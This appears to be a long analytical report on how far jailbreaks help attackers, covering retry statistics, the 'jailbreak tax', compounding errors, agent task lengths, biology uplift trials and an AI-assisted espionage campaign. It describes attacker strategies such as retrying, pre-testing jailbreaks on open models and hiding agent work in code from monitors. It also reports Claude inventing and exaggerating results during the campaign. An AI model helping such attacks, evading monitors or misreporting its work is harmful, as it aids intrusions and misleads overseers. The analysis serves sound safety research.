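The benefit of having several jailbreaks depends on how much their failures overlap. If all ten methods fail on the same questions, perhaps because the classifier is strictest on those topics, ten are no better than one. The number of narrow jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A tester would learn more by pooling the methods and checking which requests none of them works on.

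### Does asking again change the answer?

The retry formula helps an attacker only if the same request can fail on one try and succeed on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this with 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. He put each one to four small open-weight models 20 times, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help.

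Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got more than one label. Some of this variation came from changing the temperature, but at the highest setting alone, five repeats changed the label on 13 to 24 per cent of requests. Most of the others got the same label all 20 times. Stability also varied with the type of request. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed 89 per cent of requests about copyrighted material as unstable, compared with 22 per cent of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm.

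These results suggest that p varies widely between requests, as in the model by Feng and colleagues. But 20 tries are too few to show that a request will never get an answer. A request with a 1 per cent chance of an answer per try would get 20 refusals in a row 82 per cent of the time, and an attacker could still get the answer after about a hundred tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did try a hundred times. They gave Llama 2, an old and small open-weight model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With a single try for each request, none had succeeded. After 100 tries for each, the share of requests with at least one success depended on who was counting:

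| How Nguyen and colleagues judged success | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the response was | 50% |
| Informal reading by one person | about 42% |

Some of the responses that passed the weakest test were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Even the lower figures suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, although Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether some of the extra successes came from graders accepting bad text.

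The 50 per cent success rate after 100 tries could arise in very different ways. The model might have about a 0.7 per cent chance of answering any request on each try. Or it might have a 5 per cent chance of answering half of the requests and never answer the other half. Somebody who needs a particular set of 20 answers could eventually get them all by retrying in the first case, but not in the second, because the set would probably include requests the model never answers. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need the number of successes for each request.

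Changes in the grader's verdict can also look like changes in the model's behaviour. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the grader judged it harmful on every one of several checks. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower with ten checks than with one, but this decline disappeared when the team removed the randomness from the grader. The experiment is a good reason to distrust rates based on one pass by one grader, but it provides little evidence about whether a jailbreak will keep working for the person who has it.

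Attackers can also select the jailbreaks that work most dependably. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, distinguish a jailbreak's strength (its average score over ten responses) from its success (its best score among the ten). Strength is close to p in the formulas above. In tests on 20 open-weight models, a jailbreak that was strong on one model was more likely to succeed on another, especially if the two models represented text in similar ways. An attacker might therefore test jailbreaks on an open-weight model and discard the weak ones, where no developer sees the failures. The tests did not include hosted models with classifiers, so they don't show how many failures an attacker could avoid this way.

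This evidence comes mainly from small models, and none of the experiments involved monitoring or bans. They support the idea that retries work on some requests, but they cannot be used to estimate p for a well-protected model.

### Wrong answers and the O-ring model

Marta can retry after a refusal because she knows when she has been refused, but a wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. Suppose that each of her attempts has a 3 per cent chance of producing a correct answer and a 3 per cent chance of producing a plausible wrong one. If she can't tell them apart, she accepts whichever comes first, and on average half of her answers are wrong. The chance that all 20 are correct is about one in a million. If Piet gets a correct answer on 90 per cent of attempts and a plausible wrong one on 3 per cent, his chance of getting all 20 right is about 52 per cent.

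More tries do not help Marta, because she does not know which questions to repeat. The many refusals she gets make matters worse, since they give wrong answers more chances to appear before a right one. Nguyen and colleagues note the same problem in testing, where choosing among many responses can amplify a grader's false positives.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can greatly reduce the value of the product. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality q, the average share of the product's value that survives their task, and expected output depends on all the q's multiplied together. With 20 tasks, workers with a q of 0.95 preserve 36 per cent of the value on average, and workers with a q of 0.99 preserve 82 per cent. In the model,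 small differences in skill can therefore produce large differences in output.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production chain, so a restaurant cannot replace one good cook with two mediocre ones. That assumption fits undetected wrong answers well but refusals badly, because an attacker who is refused can try again, and repeated attempts replace quality with quantity.

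Checking work along the way also limits the damage from a mistake. In a variant of the model, tasks follow one another and workers can spot a defective item before anyone does more work on it. A mistake then wastes only the work already done on that item. Later mistakes waste more, so the best workers end up in the last stages. Similarly, if Piet can test each result as he goes, he only has to repeat a step when an answer is wrong. If he can only test the finished product, a wrong answer may ruin the whole project, and he may not learn which answer was wrong.

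The O-ring comparison also gives a reason to doubt that every project is all or nothing. A q of 0.95 can mean either a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 per cent of its value. Some errors in a harmful project would weaken or delay the result without preventing it, so p^n may understate the attacker's prospects.

Because the chances of passing each step multiply, a jailbreak can add more to an expert's chance of finishing than to a novice's. Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance of getting through the steps that need the model from 10 to 90 per cent. For an expert with an 80 per cent chance on everything else, the chance of finishing rises from 8 to 72 per cent. For a novice with a 5 per cent chance on everything else, it rises from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. Both become nine times as likely to finish, but the expert gains 64 percentage points and the novice gains four.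 This assumes that the model doesn't change their chances on the other steps. If it also teaches the novice how to do those steps, the novice could gain much more.

A jailbreak that covers only some steps could still help an attacker with the others. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, extend the O-ring model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better. An attacker who gets a quarter of the answers from a model may likewise have more time to work out the rest by other means, a benefit that counting answers alone would miss.

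There may also be more than one way to reach the same goal, and a missing answer stops a project only if there is no way around it. If an attacker had three separate plans, each with Piet's one-try chance of 12 per cent, the chance of at least one working would be about 32 per cent.

### Long tasks by AI agents

When a model works as an agent, a single request can involve a chain of steps. The organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a very simple rule could explain METR's results, namely that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard rate, for each minute a person would need for the task.

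Under this rule, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. If its half-life is one hour, it completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and four-hour tasks about 6 per cent of the time. It reaches 90 per cent reliability only on tasks about a seventh as long as its half-life, and 99 per cent only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Ord attributes this to long tasks consisting of many subtasks, where failing any one of them ruins the whole. This is the same arithmetic as p^n, with minutes of work in place of answers.

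The failures in METR's data are failures of ability, since these agents had no safeguards to get past on such tasks. A jailbroken agent can also fail because the jailbreak stops working. If the hazard rates for both kinds of failure are constant, they add up. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours because of its own mistakes, and another half-life of ten hours because the jailbreak may stop working. The combined half-life is five hours. A jailbreak that lasted ten times as long would raise this only to about nine hours, because the agent's own mistakes would then cause most of the failures.

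Ord's article already noted that the rule underestimates people's success on long tasks. People who completed one-and-a-half-hour tasks about half of the time still completed more than 20 per cent of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate predicts about 6 per cent. They may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. The data may also mix people of different ability. A mixed group's success rate declines more slowly than a constant hazard rate implies, even if each member's hazard rate is constant. The blind-spot jailbreak benefits from the same effect, because a method that has worked on several questions is more likely to be one of the reliable ones.

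In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate for AI agents as well. A new analysis of METR's data had found that every model became less likely to fail as it got further into a task. The analysis used a curve with an extra parameter, which equals 1 if the hazard rate is constant and is below 1 if it declines. The parameter was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

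With a value of 0.6, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half of the time would complete four-hour tasks about 20 per cent of the time, not the 6 per cent that the half-life rule predicts. An attacker who can accept a low chance of success therefore has better prospects on long tasks than the rule implies, while one who needs near-certainty has worse prospects. The agent would reach 99 per cent only on tasks less than a thousandth as long as those it completes half of the time. Ord warns that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent threshold about 20 times longer, so estimates of when an agent would be highly reliable are very uncertain.

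It is also uncertain whether task length predicts success in harmful projects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats the relationship between length and success as too weak to be meaningful if, for most of the models tested, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A harmful project could fall below that threshold if its success depended mostly on one difficult step. A jailbreak that reliably handled the routine steps would then leave the attacker little closer to finishing, while one good answer on the difficult step could be worth more than all the others.

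## Whether jailbroken answers are good enough to use

A model that has stopped refusing can still give a useless answer. Many jailbreaks alter or disguise the question, so the model may misread it, or make mistakes because it has to work out what the user wants as well as answer. Refusal training can also interfere after the model has agreed to help. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) noticed in *AgentHarm* that OpenAI's GPT-4o might start on a harmful task and then write a respectful message when the user had asked for a derogatory one.

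Someone with a single question may lose only an evening to a bad answer. In a longer project, an unnoticed wrong answer is carried into the next step, and all the work built on it may be worthless.

### Grading usefulness

Early papers on jailbreaks often counted any response without a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one such result, a claimed 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated the questions. The original paper showed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues read full answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

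Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers. A language model notes whether each response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A rambling response that contains nothing specific or convincing therefore scores zero, just as a refusal does. Souly and colleagues compared this grader with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On average it scored them only 0.01 too high, while a simple search for refusal phrases scored them 0.48 too high.

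They also used the benchmark to test 37 jailbreaks on three models. Most of the jailbreaks scored poorly, but an attacker who used the best one for each question would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model.

A convincing answer can still be wrong. Under its instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reprints, the StrongREJECT grader should comment on errors and choose the higher score when in doubt, but none of its three ratings is for correctness. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders and found that StrongREJECT was still one of the two that agreed best with human labels. That is a good reason to use it for ranking attacks, but the same plausible mistakes can fool both the grader and people without expertise in the field.

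Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks make a model less capable. In one, they used the jailbreaks on questions they gave to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the other, they used the jailbreaks on harmless exam questions they gave to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

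### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* and measured it against known correct answers. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the team made models refuse questions that anyone can mark, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They instructed some models to refuse the subject and fine-tuned others to do so. They also reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals. They used a parallel set about unicorns and other harmless oddities to check that the strange wording alone was not causing the mistakes.

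They defined the tax as

(accuracy of the unguarded model − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy of the unguarded model

If the unguarded model gets 80 per cent of questions right and 60 per cent of the jailbroken answers are right, the tax is 25 per cent. Refusals do not affect the figure, because the team measured accuracy only on the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The eight attacks tested reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92 per cent. Attacks that had a second model rewrite the request reduced it most, while fine-tuning the refusals away reduced it very little. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got past the refusals more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26 per cent.

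Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for the larger ones. If that were true of models in general, developers could expect jailbreaks to keep degrading answers as models improved.

### Stronger models lose less

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from expert red-teamers, so the collection is more realistic than one drawn only from academic papers. The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biology and other sciences, with harmless questions the models would normally answer.

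An attacker can also improve the answers by asking in a better way, for example by telling the model to reason at length or criticise its first attempt. The team therefore tried ten such prompt strategies with every jailbreak and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak, and defined relative degradation as

1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak / best accuracy without it)

An attacker has no answer key for a forbidden question, but could still choose among the ten strategies by first trying them on public exam questions, as the researchers did.

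Across all jailbreaks and tests, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 per cent. The losses differed greatly between tests.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, jailbroken | Relative loss for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
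| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

Nearly two thirds of the average loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. Without that test, the average loss would be about 3.5 per cent. Its published scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, so its contribution should be treated with some caution.

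CloningScenarios also shows that a higher tax does not necessarily mean a safer model. Raising Opus 4.6 from ordinary to maximum effort increased its jailbroken score from 62.7 to 73.2 per cent and its normal score from 75.8 to 97.0 per cent. The tax, measured as the relative loss, therefore grew from about 17 to 25 per cent. An attacker would still prefer maximum effort, because it gives more correct answers. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from 2025, did without one.

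Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. The researchers estimated how much reasoning each test demanded by comparing the model's scores when it answered immediately with its scores when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only one on WMDP Bio. Across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 per cent on WMDP Bio. But there were only five tests, which also differ in length and subject, and the team calls the pattern suggestive. Nikolić and colleagues had found no greater loss of accuracy on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones.

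The two teams probably disagree about model size in large part because they chose different attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study, 19 disguise the text in some kind of code. Transcripts from three of the Claude models show that the stronger ones decode it more successfully, and that answers are more often correct when the decoding succeeds. The attacks that lowered accuracy most in the older study rewrote the request instead, and a better model cannot recover a detail that the rewriting has lost. Lost detail can't be the whole explanation, though, because the team had told some of the rewriting models to leave the question itself unchanged. The Llama models also came from a single generation and differed mainly in size, while the Claude models differ in training and in how they reason.

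### What the averages leave out

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the attacks that do. Some jailbreaks that usually got through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, but the strongest automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy at maximum effort by only about 2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy in their safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. Given these results, that seems right to me for question-and-answer use, since a serious attacker would look for a working attack that reduces accuracy as little as possible.

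Multiple-choice tests may also understate the losses. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Haiku 4.5 falls from 39.6 points above that level to 14.1, a loss of 64 per cent, compared with 39 per cent of its raw score. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the same correction raises the loss only from about 6 to 8 per cent. Picking the right option is also easier than writing out a long procedure in full. In half of the prompt strategies, a second message gave the model the options in plain text, which an attacker hiding from a classifier might have to avoid.

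The questions were also harmless, so these tests could not show whether a model would comply with a dangerous question but give a weak answer, as GPT-4o sometimes did with its respectful messages.

All of the models came from one developer, and Zhu and colleagues ask others to repeat the work on different model families. OpenAI's CyberGym test offers some support, since the jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score when OpenAI switched blocking off.

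### Jailbroken agents

Anthropic's team also ran a preliminary test in which a research agent had to complete longer, open-ended biology tasks by using tools and delegating to other agents. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request, which scored 58.6 per cent without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40 per cent on average, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. On the agent tasks, the reductions from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent.

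Part of this loss comes from hiding the work. When the team reused the coded jailbreaks unchanged, the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, which a monitor would notice. So they told it to keep its working in code throughout, which it did in between 27.5 and 76.5 per cent of its turns, depending on the jailbreak. An agent that hid all its work might do even worse, while an attacker who designed a jailbreak for agents from the start might lose much less. Hiding does not explain the whole loss, because the jailbreaks without a code also lowered the score by at least a tenth. With only 30 tasks for each jailbreak, the 40 per cent figure suggests that agents can lose more than chatbots, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

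*AgentHarm* found little loss of ability in 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared agents' scores on harmful tasks, which needed between two and eight simulated tools, with their scores on similar harmless tasks. With refusals excluded, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9 per cent on the harmful tasks and 82 per cent on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2 and 89.9 per cent. The tasks were easy, and the attack was a single reusable text that did not have to get past a monitor. CyberGym is a harder test, but it also measured ability with nothing blocking the agent. On this evidence, a jailbroken agent keeps most of its ability when it can work openly, and the large losses appear when it also has to conceal what it is doing.

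### How small losses add up

Suppose Piet needs 20 correct answers, the unguarded model would always be right, and his jailbreak removes 7 per cent of its accuracy. If he cannot spot mistakes, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.93^20, or about 23 per cent. If the unguarded model were right only 95 per cent of the time, the chance would be about 36 per cent with that model and about 8 per cent with the jailbreak. In both cases, Piet has about 23 per cent of the chance he would have had with the unguarded model.

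| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Share of the unguarded model's chance left after 5 answers | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 7% | 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 33% | 14% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

A jailbreak tax that looks negligible on an exam can therefore matter a lot over a long project, at least if the project has no room for error. The effect also depends on the kind of answers the project needs. Over 20 answers, Piet would keep more than 60 per cent of the unguarded model's chance of getting them all right with the 2 per cent loss from WMDP Bio, but less than half of one per cent of it with the 25 per cent loss from CloningScenarios.

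The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but one error can lead to more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly look up the number assigned to a word and add it to a running total. The models were given the whole plan and all the numbers. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more mistakes later.

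Larger models had the same weakness, but the models that reasoned before answering did not. Sinha and colleagues found that one of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, so the problem is probably smaller for today's strongest models. But *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls quickly over long sequences of simple steps, and that making models larger does not by itself stop errors from compounding. An attacker who starts a new conversation for each question would keep earlier mistakes from affecting the model, but a wrong result that he carries over himself could still do damage.

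Checking helps a great deal. If Piet has a test that catches 80 per cent of wrong answers, and he asks again whenever an answer fails, his chance of ending up with 20 correct answers rises from 23 to about 74 per cent. That is better than he would do without checking if he switched to a jailbreak that reduces accuracy by only 2 per cent. A test that catches half of the mistakes raises his chance to 48 per cent, and with a perfect test he would need 21 or 22 attempts in total, on average, to get all 20.

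A user's confidence in an answer is a poor substitute for testing it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems with or without language models. Both groups substantially overestimated how often they were right, though those with the models judged their own answers somewhat more accurately.

Asking again works only if the next answer might be right. A model that gets a step wrong may repeat the same mistake every time, and Piet could then use his test to reject the answer but not to find the right one. He would need another source, or enough knowledge to work out the step himself.

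## What long weapons and intrusion projects need from a model

The calculations so far have taken n, the number of answers a project needs, as given. For a real project, n is easy to overestimate. Someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a company has hundreds of small problems to solve, but safeguards restrict the model's help with only some of them, and the attacker can often get help with those elsewhere.

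### Which steps count

The table sorts the steps of a project by where an attacker can get help with them.

| Source of help | Examples in a laboratory project | Examples in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| No model needed | Finding money, premises and materials; handling samples | Choosing a victim; deciding what to do with stolen data |
| Any model, openly | Ordinary laboratory technique | Repairing a script; explaining how a network works |
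| Weaker tools, such as search engines, textbooks and open-weight models | Published background science | Using known flaws in software that nobody has updated |
| Only a guarded frontier model | Solving a problem with a dangerous agent that published work leaves open | Finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system |

Only the steps in the bottom row count towards n. If 92 of a project's 100 steps belong in the other rows, n is 8. If each failed attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of a ban, Marta has about an 11 per cent chance of getting all eight answers. She would have practically no chance of getting all 100 if every step counted.

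In practice the rows overlap. A weaker model may give a bad answer where a frontier model would give a good one, so a novice who can't tell the difference may need the frontier model. The attacker also has to know enough about the project to list its steps and see which ones are hard. At some steps even the model without safeguards fails, so no jailbreak would help.

Steps also move between rows. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A shorter gap moves steps out of the bottom row sooner, although AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Each stronger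 frontier model also moves some steps that used to need a human expert into the bottom row.

Two studies by RAND, an American research organisation, show how quickly this can happen. In the first, people had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 to solve computer-security exercises, which involve breaking into a prepared system. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running publicly available models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether, from plain instructions with no real security knowledge.

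Those exercises probably belong in the row for open help. They are a normal part of security training, so a model has good reason to cooperate. The result can't show whether the same agent would help as readily with an attack on a real company.

### Unlimited answers in the laboratory

The best evidence on what laboratory work needs comes from a trial in which novices could ask as many questions as they liked. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus not known to cause disease.

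Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, but they could attempt each task as often as they wanted.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so any refusals could only have come from the models' own training. The trial is therefore a fair approximation of what a novice could do with a jailbreak that nearly always works.

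The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the trial. Laboratory work therefore does use many answers, as the argument's first premise claims. But nearly all of these participants still failed to finish the work.

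Lack of hands-on skill explains only part of this. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55.3 per cent of the internet group and 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded. The group with models also tended to succeed about six days sooner. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than they expected.

Part of the problem in assembling DNA was that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work. A jailbreak that made the model answer every time would not have corrected its mistakes or shown participants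 how the work is done.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the team pooled all five tasks afterwards, it estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages into which the team divided the work, so more of them might have finished with more time.

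A real project would be harder in some ways, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial used mid-2025 models, and many participants used them poorly. Despite four hours of general training in using AI, 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image. An experienced biologist would know which questions to ask and notice more of the wrong answers. The 5.2 per cent figure therefore applies to novices with 2025 models, and is weak evidence about experts or about what novices could do now.

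### A newer model with and without its safeguards

Today's models score higher than most experts on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's model, which went on sale on 17 November 2026. The versions differ in their safeguards, so readers can directly compare the model with and without them.

The versions scored between about 59 and 62 per cent on a virology test, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. These scores exclude refused questions, so they don't show how many questions a user of the public version could get answered. They do suggest that the safeguards affect whether the user gets an answer but hardly affect its quality.

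SecureBio did count refusals in another test, in which an agent tries to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. This step matters to anyone who cannot obtain dangerous material legally. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused on this test |
|---|---|
| Full safeguards, as in the public product | 100% |
| Biological classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
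| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards | 0% |

In the early version, almost all of the protection on this task came from the classifiers. The model itself would rarely have refused anyone who got past them or whom OpenAI had exempted as a trusted customer. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied the updated version before the launch. An attacker now has to overcome both the classifiers and the model's own refusals at this step. The test covers only one kind of task, so its perfect refusal rate can't be extended to the rest of biology. SecureBio also notes that jailbreaks could bypass the classifiers.

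SecureBio's tests also suggest that agents can replace some specialised tools. In one test, an agent must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The unguarded version's results ranged from 77.9 to 106.6 per cent of the published ones, and were better on some tasks. If a developer keeps such a tool private but publishes how it works, an attacker with a capable agent may not need the original.

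Given these scores, a novice with GPT-6.2 Astra would plausibly do far better than one with a model from 2025 at assembling DNA, where wrong answers held people back in the trial. The improvement is less clear for steps that depend on practice, because SecureBio's benchmarks do not put a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps at the bench.

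Automation could shrink the hands-on part of a project. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which the model had to plan a project lasting several weeks, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility and used harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. Few attackers have such a facility, but one who did could give the model some of the steps that a trained person now does without it.

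### An espionage campaign with a coding agent

For intrusions, there is evidence from a real campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

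The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as when to move from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example from the report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings.

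The operators misled the model about the purpose of the work. The campaign also showed that attackers can assemble harmful work from requests that each look harmless.

Claude often exaggerated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group made up for some of the model's limits with ordinary tools, and most of its software was open-source security programs that anyone can download. In the sorting above, many of its technical steps therefore needed nothing special. The model mainly ran the programs and connected the results.

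At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several every second, which supports the premise that long intrusions need many answers from a model. It is much weaker evidence that needing many answers protects anyone. The calculations for Marta assume that she has to get past the safeguards again for each answer, whereas GTG-1002 mostly needed the same false story to keep working. While it did, the model treated much of the work as routine.

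Monitoring eventually detected the campaign through its sustained activity, despite what the model believed. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation, but by then the group had stolen data from some of its targets.

### Whether the operators had a universal jailbreak

The campaign's jailbreak probably counts as universal under OpenAI's definition, which requires success across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. The same kind of deception got the model to carry out every stage of an intrusion, against many targets.

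FAR.AI's threshold is harder to apply because nobody tried the method on a fixed list of requests. Anthropic does not report how many requests the model refused, and a method that worked on everything the group asked might have failed on half of a standard list. Davies's definition also requires enough accurate information to complete a long process. The group completed several intrusions, but its operators first had to filter out invented results.

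The campaign also raises a problem that the definitions don't settle. Companies routinely pay security testers to attack their networks, and a developer may want its model to help those testers. If the model would be right to do a task for an honest tester, an attacker who gets the same task done under false pretences has not obtained a forbidden answer in the way that someone who extracts a nerve agent recipe has. The safeguards failed to detect the purpose of the work as a whole.

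It seems fair to call the method "universal in effect for this operation" because it gave the attackers what they would have wanted from a universal jailbreak. A tester who counted how many forbidden questions the model answered might not have noticed this. The evidence is limited, since it comes from a single account by Anthropic, whose model was involved, and Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the speed and volume of the requests.

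### When the model itself cannot finish

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, notes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that an intrusion can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort across many stages. Even if an attacker's jailbreak never fails, the model can still fail at the work in any of those stages.

AISI measures this with simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The steps form nine milestones, and a run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

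AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts.

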